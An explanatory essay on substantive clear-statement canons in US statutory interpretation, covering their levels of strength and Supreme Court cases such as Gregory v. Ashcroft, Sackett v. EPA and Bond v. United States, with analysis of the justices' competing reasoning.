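# Substantive clear-statement canons in US statutory interpretation

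## What clear-statement rules are and how strong they can be

In United States law, a clear-statement rule is a rule of statutory interpretation under which courts do not give a statute a particular legal effect unless its text clearly provides for it. These rules apply to effects that judges regard as unusual or weighty, such as intervening in how a state government operates, exposing a government to lawsuits, changing the legal consequences of past conduct, or ending rights secured by a treaty. Congress often has the power to do these things, and clear-statement rules leave that power in place but govern how clearly Congress must write to use it.

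Congress ordinarily makes a statute when both of its houses pass the same text and the president signs it. The states have their own legislatures, governors and courts. Congress may act only under powers the Constitution grants, but those powers have become very broad, and a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law. Loose wording in a federal statute can therefore alter a state's affairs, and much of the argument over clear-statement rules is about who should bear the risk of loose wording.

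A court interprets a statute when the parties to a real dispute disagree about how it applies to them. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of Congress, sorts the judge's tools into five groups: the ordinary meaning of the words, the rest of the statute, the canons of construction (general rules or presumptions for reading statutes), the legislative history (committee reports and other records of Congress's deliberations), and how the law has worked or would work in practice. If Congress dislikes the result, it can amend the statute, but this can be slow and uncertain, according to an earlier guide, the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2014).

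Most American judges accept the ideal of faithful agency, which requires a court interpreting a statute to carry out what the legislature enacted, not the court's own policy. They disagree about how to do this. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the statute, and they readily consult legislative history to find out. Textualists hold that a statute means what its enacted words, read in context, convey to a reasonable reader. In *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, Eidelson and Stephenson (2023) divide textualism into three commitments: Congress makes law only by formally enacting a text, judges must apply that law without improving it, and the text's content is what a reasonable reader would take the lawmaker to have said.

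The standard example of the difference is *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). Congress had forbidden bringing foreigners into the country "to perform labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired a rector from England. The Supreme Court ruled for the church, reasoning that Congress had been concerned with manual labour. Textualists reply that the words cover the rector, and that only Congress may narrow a law it wrote more broadly than it meant to.

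### Semantic and substantive canons

Some canons, called semantic canons, generalise about how people use words and grammar. One is the last-antecedent canon, under which a limiting phrase normally applies only to the item just before it. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), the Supreme Court illustrated it with parents who leave a teenage son alone for the weekend and threaten to punish him if he throws a party or does anything else "that damages the house". If he throws a party and nothing breaks, he can still be punished, because the quoted phrase doesn't apply to the party. The canon describes how people normally use English, so it can mislead in a particular case.

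A substantive canon favours or disfavours a legal result because of a value outside the particular statute. An old example is the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The usual defence of lenity is that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime, not that it describes how English speakers talk.

The two families are not neatly separated. Eidelson and Stephenson classify a canon by its justification. In their view, a textualist can comfortably use a canon that helps to show what a reasonable reader would take Congress to have said, even if it rests on assumptions about what lawmakers usually want. A canon whose force comes from anything else is substantive. The same canon can be defended in both ways. Judges might presume that federal statutes apply only within the country because readers naturally assume so, or because judges want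 to avoid friction with foreign governments.

Clear-statement rules are substantive canons, and unusually powerful ones.

### From tie-breaker to super-strong rule

Two canons can protect the same value and still produce opposite results, because one gives way to evidence that the other excludes. Canons can be sorted into four levels of strength. The definitions of the top three come from *Quasi-Constitutional Law*, an article by the law professors Eskridge and Frickey (1992) that still supplies much of the vocabulary. Judges use the terms more loosely than scholars do.

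A canon is weakest when it serves only as a tie-breaker. A judge then applies it only if every ordinary tool, including context, purpose and (for judges who consult it) legislative history, leaves two readings about equally good, so it never displaces the best reading. The rule of lenity often works roughly this way. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), two parts of the same Act punished a convicted felon for receiving a firearm, one with up to five years in prison and the other with up to two. The defendant wanted the lower maximum, but the Court found the text unambiguous and so did not apply lenity.

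Under a rebuttable presumption, the judge starts by assuming that Congress meant to respect some policy, and the party on the other side must produce persuasive evidence against that assumption from the statute's text, purpose or legislative history. In *Bryan v. Itasca County* (1976), a Minnesota county tried to tax a mobile home that belonged to a Native American living on a reservation. Some of the statutory language could have supported the tax, but the Court presumed against ending tribal immunities. It would have accepted proof from the face of the Act, or from the surrounding circumstances and legislative history, but found neither sufficient. A presumption can thus defeat a reading that the other evidence slightly favors, but strong evidence overcomes the presumption.

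A clear-statement rule narrows the evidence to the statutory text. The judge still reads the text as a whole, so definitions and neighbouring sections matter, but a committee report cannot supply what the words leave unclear. *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991) shows the cost. The dissenters had gathered a good deal of evidence that Congress, in banning job discrimination in 1964, assumed that the ban would protect Americans working abroad for American companies. The majority wanted clear text and did not find it. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that rules of this type do less to reveal what Congress intended than to shield certain values from an intention that Congress has expressed too weakly. (The Court has since disputed whether its presumption about conduct abroad is a clear-statement rule at all.)

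According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023), most substantive canons only let a court choose among plausible readings of an ambiguous text, but a clear-statement rule may lead it to adopt a reading it considers second-best. Justice Amy Coney Barrett calls canons that can override the best reading "strong-form".

Only unmistakable text aimed at the specific effect in dispute can satisfy a super-strong clear-statement rule. General words may fail even when they literally cover the case. Eskridge and Frickey's example from foreign affairs is *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986). A statute directed the executive to certify any country whose nationals' fishing would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. Japanese whalers regularly exceeded the international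 limits. The Court nevertheless held that the executive could decline to certify Japan, because Congress had not clearly provided that exceeding the limits always diminished their effectiveness. The majority did not call this a super-strong rule, and it is arguable whether the Court applied one or simply deferred to the executive.

### One invented statute on all four rungs

Suppose Congress enacts this sentence: "Any employer shall give each employee one full day of rest a week." Clerks at a state legislature, who work every day while it is in session, claim their day off. The state relies on a canon against reading federal law to regulate how a state legislature runs itself. The word "any" favours the clerks, as does the lack of an exemption for states. But a later section mentions an employer's "customers", which suggests that "employer" means a business. Suppose the judge thinks the clerks'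 reading is slightly better.

The table shows whether the day of rest binds the legislature, first under that text and then under three variations.

| Version of the statute | Tie-breaker | Rebuttable presumption | Clear-statement rule | Super-strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any employer", with no further evidence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same text, and a committee report expects legislative staff to benefit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
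| Text defines "employer" as any public or private body that pays wages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Text defines "employer" to include "a State and its legislature" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first version, the clerks win only if the canon is a tie-breaker, because their reading is slightly stronger and there is no tie to break. If the canon is a presumption, it outweighs that slight advantage and they lose. The committee report lets them overcome the presumption, even though the Act's text is unchanged, but it doesn't help them under a clear-statement rule. They then need clearer text, and how much clearer depends on whether the rule accepts a broad definition or requires the Act to single out state legislatures.

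The result in the second row also depends on the judge. A textualist who gives committee reports no weight would find the presumption unrebutted, just as in the first row. For such a judge, a presumption and a clear-statement rule are fairly similar, because text is nearly the only evidence that counts under either.

### What Eskridge and Frickey said was new

Eskridge and Frickey compared the Supreme Court's use of constitutionally inspired canons in the second half of the 1970s with its practice from 1981 to 1991. The list of canons had changed little, but the strength of particular canons and the values they served had changed. The later Court relied less on canons that protect individual rights and more on canons that protect the structure of government, above all the position of the states. It also preferred clear-statement rules to presumptions, a preference they connected with its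 growing textualism. They considered a set of super-strong clear-statement rules the most striking innovation.

Eskridge and Frickey's best evidence that these rules grew stronger comes from lawsuits against states. Sovereign immunity protects a government from being sued unless it waives the immunity or Congress validly abrogates it, meaning that Congress authorises suits against another government. In a 1973 case, state employees in Missouri sued under the federal wage-and-hours law. Congress had extended that law to state employees in 1966 but had not changed its section on lawsuits. The Court looked at the legislative history, found nothing to suggest that Congress thought it was abrogating state immunity, and ruled against the employees. In *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985), the Court announced that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the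 statute", so evidence outside the text would no longer be enough. Eskridge and Frickey called this a "steroidal transformation" of the old presumption. They complained that it tricked Congress, because statutes that would have passed the test in force when Congress wrote them failed the new one.

Eskridge and Frickey's larger point is that the Court was strengthening the canons that protect states while relaxing the constitutional limits on Congress's power over them. In 1976 the Court had held, by five votes to four, that Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to regulate certain core functions of the states. In 1985, again by five to four, it overruled that decision and left the protection of the states mainly to politics. The Court was thus reserving its most demanding rules of interpretation for areas where the Constitution let Congress do almost anything. Eskridge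 and Frickey called the result "quasi-constitutional law," in which judges let Congress legislate but required extraordinarily specific text before reading a statute to limit the states or the executive.

They saw a respectable case for this, since such rules make Congress consider values that courts cannot easily enforce in other ways. But they criticized the practice as a backdoor form of the constitutional activism that most of the justices publicly denounced, and they said the Court applied its canons unevenly.

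Their account seems persuasive on the immunity cases, where the Court explicitly changed its own test, but it is more speculative as a general theory. They read leading cases closely but did not count decisions, and they conceded that the Court was moving tentatively and that much of what it did may have been unconscious. The difference between a clear-statement rule and a super-strong one is also a matter of degree, and the justices rarely say where the line falls. The Court has continued to use clear-statement rules. In the term that began in October 2022, it expressly mentioned them in more opinions than in the previous four terms combined, according to a Congressional Research Service count.

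### Clear text without magic words

Clear-statement rules do not require Congress to recite a formula or name the very thing it means to affect. The Supreme Court has taken this view even for immunity, where its test is among the strictest. The best recent illustration is *Lac du Flambeau Band of Lake Superior Chippewa Indians v. Coughlin*, which the Court decided by eight votes to one in June 2023, according to Ballotpedia. The question was whether the Bankruptcy Code abrogates the sovereign immunity of Native American tribes. The Code abrogates the immunity of governments, which it defines with a list that ends in a catch-all for every other foreign or domestic government. The list does not mention tribes, and the tribe pointed out that Congress had named tribes expressly in other statutes and could have done so here.

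The majority answered that Congress "need not use any particular words". It reasoned that the Code unequivocally reaches all governments and that tribes are undoubtedly governments, so the Code reaches tribes. Because it considered each step beyond reasonable dispute, it found the text unmistakable.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting alone, applied the same test and reached the opposite answer. He argued that tribes have a unique status in American law and are neither foreign nor domestic governments in the ordinary sense. He thought this reading was correct, but it only had to be plausible for the Code to fail the clear-statement rule.

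The disagreement shows that, in practice, a text is clear when it leaves no plausible way to avoid the effect. Congress can most safely achieve this by naming the thing in dispute, but a general category can also work if nobody can sensibly deny that the thing belongs to it. That is why one cell of the table reads "Doubtful". A definition of "employer" that covers every public body that pays wages does not mention state legislatures, and it is probably not targeted enough under Eskridge and Frickey's description of a super-strong rule. It might well be enough under the reasoning of the *Lac du Flambeau* majority, because a state legislature is plainly a public body that pays its clerks.

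## Gregory v. Ashcroft and the retirement of state judges

The Missouri Constitution required most state judges to retire at 70. Two judges who wanted to stay on the bench, Ellis Gregory and Anthony Nugent, sued the governor, John Ashcroft. A governor had appointed each of them, and voters had since kept them in office in unopposed yes-or-no elections.

The judges relied mainly on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which generally forbids employers to force out workers aged 40 or over because of their age. Congress extended the Act to state governments in 1974. The Supreme Court upheld that extension in *EEOC v. Wyoming* (1983), a case about a game warden whom Wyoming had forced to retire at 55, so Missouri could hardly deny that the Act bound it as an employer. The difficulty was the Act's definition of "employee", which excludes elected state officials, their personal staff,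 appointees "on the policymaking level", and immediate advisers on the legal powers of the office.

Missouri argued that judges make policy whenever they develop the common law, the law built up through court decisions, so an appointed judge is "an appointee on the policymaking level." The judges replied that they settle disputes and do not make policy. They added that even if they did, the exclusion lists such appointees between personal staff and immediate advisers, who work closely with an elected official, and no governor supervises a judge. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the Court ruled for Missouri by seven votes to two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion did not decide which side had read the exclusion correctly.

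### From state self-government to a demand for plain text

O'Connor began with the reasons for having states before turning to the Act. She wrote that decentralised government can adapt to local needs, gives citizens more chances to take part, permits experiments, and has to compete for people who can move elsewhere. The main benefit, in her view, was that state and federal governments can check each other's abuses. She called Congress's ability to override state law an extraordinary power in a federal system and assumed that Congress does not use it lightly.

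O'Connor then treated the retirement rule as close to the core of Missouri's statehood. Many federal laws displace state regulation of private activity, but the federal age discrimination law, if it applied, would displace a choice that the people of Missouri had made in their constitution about who may exercise the state's authority over them. O'Connor found support in cases about noncitizens, in which the Court normally closely reviews state laws that exclude them from jobs but lets states reserve important public offices for citizens. She borrowed the *Atascadero* test for lawsuits against states and required Congress to make any intention to upset the usual balance between state and federal power unmistakably clear in the text.

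O'Connor said that *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) constrained the Court from considering directly whether Congress has the power to set the retirement age of state judges. *Garcia* had left the states to rely mainly on politics, including their representation in Congress, for protection from federal power. The dispute in that case began in 1979, when federal labour officials concluded that San Antonio's public transit authority had to pay the federal minimum wage and overtime. The authority invoked *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), which had shielded states from those requirements "in areas of traditional governmental functions". Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted with the majority in *Usery*, changed sides and wrote the opinion in *Garcia*, where he called the attempt to mark off protected state functions "unsound in principle and unworkable in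 practice".

O'Connor had dissented in *Garcia*, but in *Gregory* she used its reasoning to justify the clear-statement rule. If the states depend on the political process for protection, their representatives need to be able to see how a bill would affect the states. A court that reads an unclear provision against the states may impose a burden that nobody in Congress openly proposed and that the states had no occasion to fight. Courts should therefore be certain that Congress meant to intrude. O'Connor added that the rule might also let the Court avoid a constitutional question. Scholars have since developed this idea into a theory of constitutional limits that judges underenforce.

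The political-process argument fits the facts of *Gregory* only in part. The states had every reason to know in 1974 that Congress was about to regulate how they treated their employees, because the amendment named them. But the scope of the exemption for elected officers and policymaking appointees was unclear, and a state official who read it might well have assumed that it covered judges and so seen no reason to lobby.

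### Clearly included, not clearly excluded

In an ordinary dispute about this definition, a court would start from the general rule that the Act protects people whom a state employs, then ask whether the exclusion covers judges. If the exclusion fit them poorly, the judges would win. O'Connor conceded that it did, calling the phrase "an odd way for Congress to exclude judges". Congress could simply have written that judges are not employees.

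Justice O'Connor wrote that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act would cover state judges only if it plainly included them; the lack of a plain exclusion was not enough. The Act did not have to mention judges by name, but "it must be plain to anyone reading the Act that it covers judges". The Act's definition of "employee" left out most important state officials, and a judge might count as a policymaking appointee, so the Court held that coverage was not plain and the Act did not apply.

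A reader who thinks it 70% likely that the exclusion does not reach judges should ordinarily rule for the judges, because theirs is the better reading. Under *Gregory*, the same reader should rule for Missouri if the remaining 30% represents a plausible reading of the text, because uncertainty about the exception makes it uncertain whether the Act covers the judges, and the state gets the benefit of that doubt. Congress therefore takes a risk when it drafts an exemption, since a vague one can narrow an Act that otherwise clearly covers states.

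### White's and Blackmun's objections

Seven justices voted for Missouri, but only five adopted the new rule. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Missouri should win but did not join O'Connor's reasoning about the Act. He thought the rule was unnecessary because the ordinary meaning of the exclusion settled the case. He reasoned that judges set policy when they develop the common law and run the courts, and that the text did not limit the exclusion to appointees who answer to an elected official.

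White also thought the rule unsound. Congress had already said plainly that the Act applied to states, and in his view no precedent required it to say so again for each kind of state employee. He thought the rule also revived the judge-made zone of specially protected state activity that *Garcia* had rejected. He complained that the majority had not explained whether the rule applied only to the qualifications of state officials or to any governmental function of a state, or whether courts could still consult a statute's purpose and history. He predicted that states would claim exemption from all sorts of federal laws, and that Congress would have to write long lists of the state functions it meant to regulate.

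Blackmun, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, shared White's objections to the rule but thought the judges should win. He read "appointee on the policymaking level" in light of the phrases on either side of it. Personal staff and immediate advisers work with an elected official and are accountable to that official, so he concluded that the policymaking appointee must also meet both conditions. A judge, once appointed, is supposed to be independent of the governor. Blackmun found support in the legislative history of the same exclusion in an earlier civil-rights law, which indicated that Congress wanted it read narrowly, and in the view of the federal agency that enforced the Act. Awkwardly, his reading would protect appointed judges but not elected judges, who do the same work.

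Only five justices thus adopted the rule. The other four interpreted the exclusion without it and split two to two on what it meant, which is decent evidence for O'Connor's view that the text was unclear. *Gregory* is also a poor test of how much difference the rule makes, since Missouri would have won under White's approach as well.

### Which state affairs require plain text

The Court passed up an early chance to answer White's question about scope in *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998). A court had sentenced Ronald Yeskey to 18 to 36 months and recommended him for a boot camp for first offenders, which could have led to parole in six months. The prison authorities turned him down because he had a history of high blood pressure. He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids a "public entity" to discriminate against a qualified person because of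 a disability.

Pennsylvania argued that *Gregory* should apply because running prisons is as basic to a state as choosing its officials. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, replied in a brief supporting Yeskey that prison management was not the kind of core function *Gregory* covered. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, acknowledged that states have a strong interest in their prisons but assumed without deciding that the rule applied. He thought the text easily satisfied it, because the Act defines a public entity to include any department, agency or other "instrumentality of a State", and a state prison is one.

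The prison authorities argued that other parts of the statute were ambiguous. According to *Pa. Dep't of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1999), an article on the decision, they said that prisoners do not receive "benefits" in the usual sense, that "qualified individual" does not naturally describe an inmate, and that the Act's findings never mentioned prisons. Scalia answered that some prison programmes, including the boot camp, do offer benefits and have entry qualifications. He added that if Congress had not thought about prisons, this showed only that it had written a broad law. The important difference from *Gregory* was that the disabilities Act had no ambiguous exception. Courts still use the decision in prisoners' suits. In 2025 a federal court in Maryland quoted its line on prisons and the definition of "public entity", according to Go Syfert's *Pennsylvania Dep't of Corr. v. Yeskey*, an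 entry in an automated citation index.

Equally broad wording was not clear enough in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrides state and local laws that prohibit "any entity" from providing telecommunications services. Missouri had barred its cities and towns from selling such services, and a group of municipalities argued that the Act overrode the ban. The Federal Communications Commission disliked such bans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's petition to the Court, *FCC v. Missouri Municipal League*, the commission had encouraged states not to enact absolute bans in an earlier decision about a similar Texas law. It had nonetheless applied *Gregory* and concluded that "any entity" did not refer clearly enough to municipalities. The federal government therefore defended a narrow reading of the Act in court, arguing that a broad one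 would dictate how states divide authority between themselves and their subdivisions.

Justice David Souter accepted that reading for the Court, but most of his opinion concerned practical consequences. A city has only the powers and money its state allows it, so removing the ban might leave the city legally free to sell telephone service but still unable to do so. A state that had once permitted municipal service might never be able to withdraw that permission. Souter then turned to *Gregory* and required a plain statement before federal law could limit a state's control over its own subdivisions. Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have relied on *Gregory* alone, because he did not think that avoiding unhappy consequences was a good enough reason to read a statute a particular way. Stevens, the only dissenter, thought that Congress had meant to protect municipal providers too.

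*Nixon* is closer to *Gregory* than *Yeskey* is, because it concerned how a state distributes its own powers. But it is weaker evidence of what the rule can do by itself, since Souter had already found the municipalities' reading close to unworkable. Together, *Nixon* and *Yeskey* suggest that a general noun can meet the standard if a definition applies it to state bodies, and may fail if it could just as naturally refer to private companies. Missouri would probably have lost if Congress had written "any entity, including a political subdivision of a State".

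### Sackett and the regulation of private land

Unlike these cases, *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) required Congress to speak with special clarity before regulating private people. Michael and Chantell Sackett had begun filling a lot near a lake in Idaho to build a house, and the Environmental Protection Agency told them that the lot contained wetlands protected by the Clean Water Act, which applies to "the waters of the United States". All nine justices agreed that the Act did not reach the Sacketts' land, but they split five to four on the test, as The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Honing a New Weapon Against Federal Agencies* explains. Justice Samuel Alito's majority limited the Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a covered body of water, making it hard to tell where the water ends and the wetland begins.

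Alito argued mainly from the word "waters". He added that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly alter the balance between federal and state power and the government's power over private property. He was quoting a 2020 decision about a gas pipeline under a hiking trail. According to the American Bar Association's *Does Sackett Bring Clarity to Waters of the United States*, his reasons for applying this rule included the states' "primary roles" in regulating land and water use. The Court had likewise relied on the federal balance in *Bond v. United States* (2014) to limit a law aimed at individuals, though that case concerned crime.

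The four other justices pointed to a 1977 amendment that refers to wetlands "adjacent" to covered waters. They said that a house can be adjacent to another without touching it, and that federal agencies had for decades treated wetlands as adjacent even when a dike or a dune separated them from the water. Justice Elena Kagan thought the text was clear enough and that the majority had avoided it with a "pop-up clear-statement rule", a phrase that The New York Sun's *Supreme Court’s Effort To Define ‘Water’ Unleashes Flood of Controversy* quotes. According to E&E News' *‘Thumb on the scale’*, Alito answered that his colleagues had ignored the words that set the Act's geographic limits. Since he considered his reading the best one on the text alone, it is uncertain whether the demand for exceedingly clear language changed the result.

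Sackett v. EPA changed what triggers the clear-statement rule. In Gregory, O'Connor had set the qualifications of state judges apart from the much larger field of matters that states traditionally regulate. Land use belongs to that larger field, and Missouri's authority over its own judges differs in kind from Idaho's authority over what the Sacketts may build. A rule that protects both is hard to confine, because most environmental law affects what people may do on their land. Courts also need a baseline to judge whether a reading of a statute changes the federal balance. The Court worried about a significant alteration of that balance, but the agencies had claimed at least some physically separated wetlands since the 1970s, so the majority's reading was arguably the larger change in practice.

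In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court upheld federal power over marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use. *A False Dawn for Federalism*, an article the Cato Institute published well before *Sackett*, argued that if Congress's commerce power reaches that far, it is hard to see how any use of it could raise a constitutional doubt or enter a field reserved to the states, and so trigger a clear-statement rule. That seems right about rules that protect traditional state subjects such as land use. The argument has less force against *Gregory* and *Nixon*. In both cases, federal law would have changed who may exercise a state's own authority, and the Court could identify that intrusion without first deciding which subjects belong to the states.

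## Bond v. United States and the reach of a broad criminal law

The states also handle most ordinary crime themselves, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court relied on that fact to narrow a federal criminal law with a very broad definition. Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist from Lansdale, Pennsylvania. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her own husband was the father. She stole an arsenic-based compound from the chemical manufacturer she worked for and bought potassium dichromate, which people use to print photographs, on Amazon. According to Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times over about seven months and spread the chemicals on the car door, the mailbox and the door knob. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only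 to give Haynes a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but once, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

Haynes repeatedly called the local police, who took no action and eventually told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors put up cameras and filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors brought an unremarkable charge of mail theft against Bond, but also charged her with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon but reserved the right to appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. The New York Times reported that she received a six-year sentence.

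### The words of the Act

The weapons charges came from a 1998 Act that Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that 190 countries had joined by the time of the decision. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly possess or use a chemical weapon. The penalty can be any number of years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the offender kills someone. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the person has it for a permitted purpose, such as a peaceful one. A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals.

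These words cover what Bond did. Both of her chemicals can kill, and the word "can" makes the test what a chemical is capable of doing, so it doesn't matter that the burn was trivial or that she hoped to cause only a rash. She knew what she was spreading, and injuring a rival is not a peaceful purpose in any ordinary sense.

Bond argued that "peaceful" should mean "not warlike", so the Act would not have covered a private quarrel. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this more defensible than the reading Roberts adopted, but still wrong. The Act separately exempts pepper spray and other self-defence devices. Since people don't use pepper spray for warlike purposes, Bond's reading would have made that exemption unnecessary.

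Bond also argued that Congress's power to carry out treaties could not extend to an ordinary assault. The government relied on *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which lets Congress pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even on a subject it could not otherwise regulate. In the trial court, it had disavowed any reliance on the power over interstate commerce, which Congress often uses to create crimes. Roberts left the constitutional question open because the Court normally avoids deciding such questions if it can resolve the case on another ground, and he could resolve this case by interpreting the Act.

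### How Roberts narrowed it

Roberts, writing for six justices, argued that nobody would naturally call Bond's method a chemical weapon. He said an educated speaker of English distinguishes between using a chemical weapon and using a chemical in a way that does some harm. Dictionaries describe a weapon as an instrument of combat, and smearing irritants on a door knob is not combat. The same substances might be chemical weapons if someone poisoned a city's water supply with them, so in his view the natural meaning depends on the circumstances as well as the chemical. He added that under the literal definition, a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be a federal criminal.

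Roberts was also concerned about state policing. Pennsylvania's laws against simple assault, reckless endangerment and harassment probably covered Bond's conduct, and the state does prosecute poisoners, including a woman accused of feeding her husband and daughter burritos laced with prescription drugs. The government objected that Pennsylvania had charged Bond only with a minor offence for harassing calls and letters, but Roberts thought that was the state's choice. Federal prosecutors had brought only a handful of cases under the Act, mostly over terrorist plots or substances that could badly hurt many people. Roberts feared that the government's reading would turn the Act into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

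He therefore applied the clear-statement rule from *Gregory*. Roberts wrote that the Court "can insist on a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes". He held that the definition did not provide one, because it was merely general. He did not say what would have been enough. Presumably Congress could have added a sentence applying the Act to assaults with no connection to war or terrorism, just as it had added one extending the Act to crimes that Americans commit abroad.

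### Whether consequences can make a text ambiguous

The judgment was unanimous, but Scalia, Thomas and Alito concurred only in the result (Bennett, 2014, *Bond v. United States Decided*). They thought the Act plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

Scalia objected mainly to how the majority found the statute ambiguous. Roberts had written that the ambiguity "derives from the improbably broad reach of the key statutory definition", from the serious consequences of reading the definition that way, and from the lack of any apparent need to do so. A judge ordinarily finds first that a text could mean two things and then uses a canon to choose between them. In Scalia's view, the majority had started with the broad reading's effect on the balance between state and federal power, decided that it was disruptive, and concluded that a clear text must be ambiguous.

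Scalia also rejected the appeal to ordinary meaning. A legislature defines a term so that readers will use the definition, which would have little point if courts could return to ordinary meaning whenever the two differed. He accepted that the defined term can help clarify an unclear word in its definition. If a definition of "breeze" contains the word "draft", for example, readers know that "draft" means a current of air, not conscription or beer. But he saw no unclear word in this definition. He added that the majority had made the crime vague, since people would now have to guess which chemicals, in which circumstances, an ordinary person associates with chemical warfare. Household detergent seemed to fall outside the statute, but he asked whether it still would if someone poured it into a neighbourhood water fountain.

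Roberts replied that the disagreement came down to whether the Act was "utterly clear", and that it was not. This reply is not very convincing, because he never identified a word in the definition that could mean two things. The gap between the label and the definition is at least a fact about language, and it might make a reader wonder whether Congress had noticed how broad the definition was. But the household examples overstate the problem. Detergent is not a chemical weapon while a family keeps it for cleaning, because cleaning is a peaceful purpose. That reasoning does not resolve the goldfish example, but a court could exempt the goldfish owner without exempting Bond, who took a potentially lethal compound to another woman's home in order to hurt her. The other two grounds, serious consequences and lack of need, are reasons to hope that Congress wrote something narrower, but they do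 not show that it did.

Part of Roberts's opinion offers a better defence of the result, one that doesn't require the statute to be ambiguous. He pointed out that courts sometimes add limits to clear words. They presume that a crime inherited from the common law requires a guilty state of mind, even if the statute mentions none, and that federal laws apply only within the United States. If Congress also legislates against the background of a presumption that it leaves local crime to the states, a statute can be clear in every other respect and still fail to overcome that presumption. Scalia accepted the older presumptions as realistic assessments of what Congress intends, but he did not think this one was.

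Anyone who accepts this defence must still explain why a sweeping definition was not clear enough. In *Yeskey*, the Court had unanimously applied a broad definition to state prisons, whether or not Congress had thought about prisons. A post on the Marquette University Law School faculty blog argued that even if the Court could demand a clear statement in *Bond*, the definition seemed to supply one. If it did not, the rule in *Bond* is close to what Eskridge and Frickey called super-strong, because general words were not enough even though they literally covered the case.

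### The earlier cases on guns and arson

Roberts presented the decision as a continuation of two earlier Supreme Court rulings. The first, *United States v. Bass* (1971), concerned a statute that punished a felon who "receives, possesses, or transports in commerce or affecting commerce" any firearm. Prosecutors did not try to connect Bass's guns with interstate commerce because they read the phrase about commerce as limiting only "transports". The last-antecedent canon favours that reading, but applying the phrase to all three verbs makes just as much sense.

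The Court chose the narrower reading, relying partly on the rule of lenity and partly on the states' usual responsibility for policing mere gun possession. Lower courts soon applied this reading. In *United States v. Roy Puckett* (1972), the Fourth Circuit reversed a conviction in a few sentences because the government had not proved a link with commerce. But the narrowing turned out to be modest, because in 1977 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove the link by showing that the gun had previously travelled in interstate commerce.

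*Jones v. United States* (2000) concerned a federal law against burning property "used in" interstate commerce or in an activity affecting it. Jones had thrown a petrol bomb into his cousin's home. The government argued that the owner used the house in commerce because its mortgage, insurance and gas all came from other states. The Court unanimously rejected the argument because people ordinarily use a home to live in. In *Bond*, Scalia argued that the meaning of "used" had decided *Jones* and that the Court's remarks there about the states were irrelevant. Roberts answered that the Court had called its reading in *Jones* the most sensible one, which implied that others were possible.

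Whoever was right about *Jones*, the text was ambiguous in both earlier cases. In *Bass*, it was unclear which of the preceding words a phrase modified, and in *Jones*, a verb could be read broadly or narrowly. The definition in *Bond* had no comparable ambiguity, so Scalia seems right to distinguish the earlier cases. They support giving weight to the states' role in policing once a text is unclear, but they give little support to the way the majority found the text in *Bond* unclear.

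### Gorsuch and Barrett on what the Court did

The justices still disagree about what kind of decision *Bond* was, and the issue came up again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett both voted with the majority but wrote separately about the major questions doctrine, which requires clear congressional authorisation when the executive claims an extraordinary power under a statute. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about student loans, Barrett had explained the doctrine as a way of reading words in context. According to Gorsuch, she had used *Bond* as an example of common sense.

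Gorsuch thought that common sense could not have produced the result. It is hardly obvious, he wrote, that an arsenic compound falls outside the category of chemicals that can cause permanent harm. He concluded that the Court had relied on a clear-statement rule grounded in the Constitution's protection of the states, and he quoted Roberts's sentence insisting on a clear indication.

Barrett's reply did not mention *Bond*. She denied having said that common sense alone explained the major questions cases, and wrote that context also includes background legal conventions and the structure of the Constitution. In *Bond*, that would mean a reader who knows that states handle ordinary assaults would naturally take a chemical weapons law not to cover them.

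Some of the opinion fits Barrett's account, since Roberts described his narrow reading as a fair one. But the order of his argument fits Gorsuch's account better. Roberts first demanded a clear indication, held that the definition did not give one, and only then considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". Another difficulty for Barrett's approach is that an explicit definition is itself context, and usually the most important kind.

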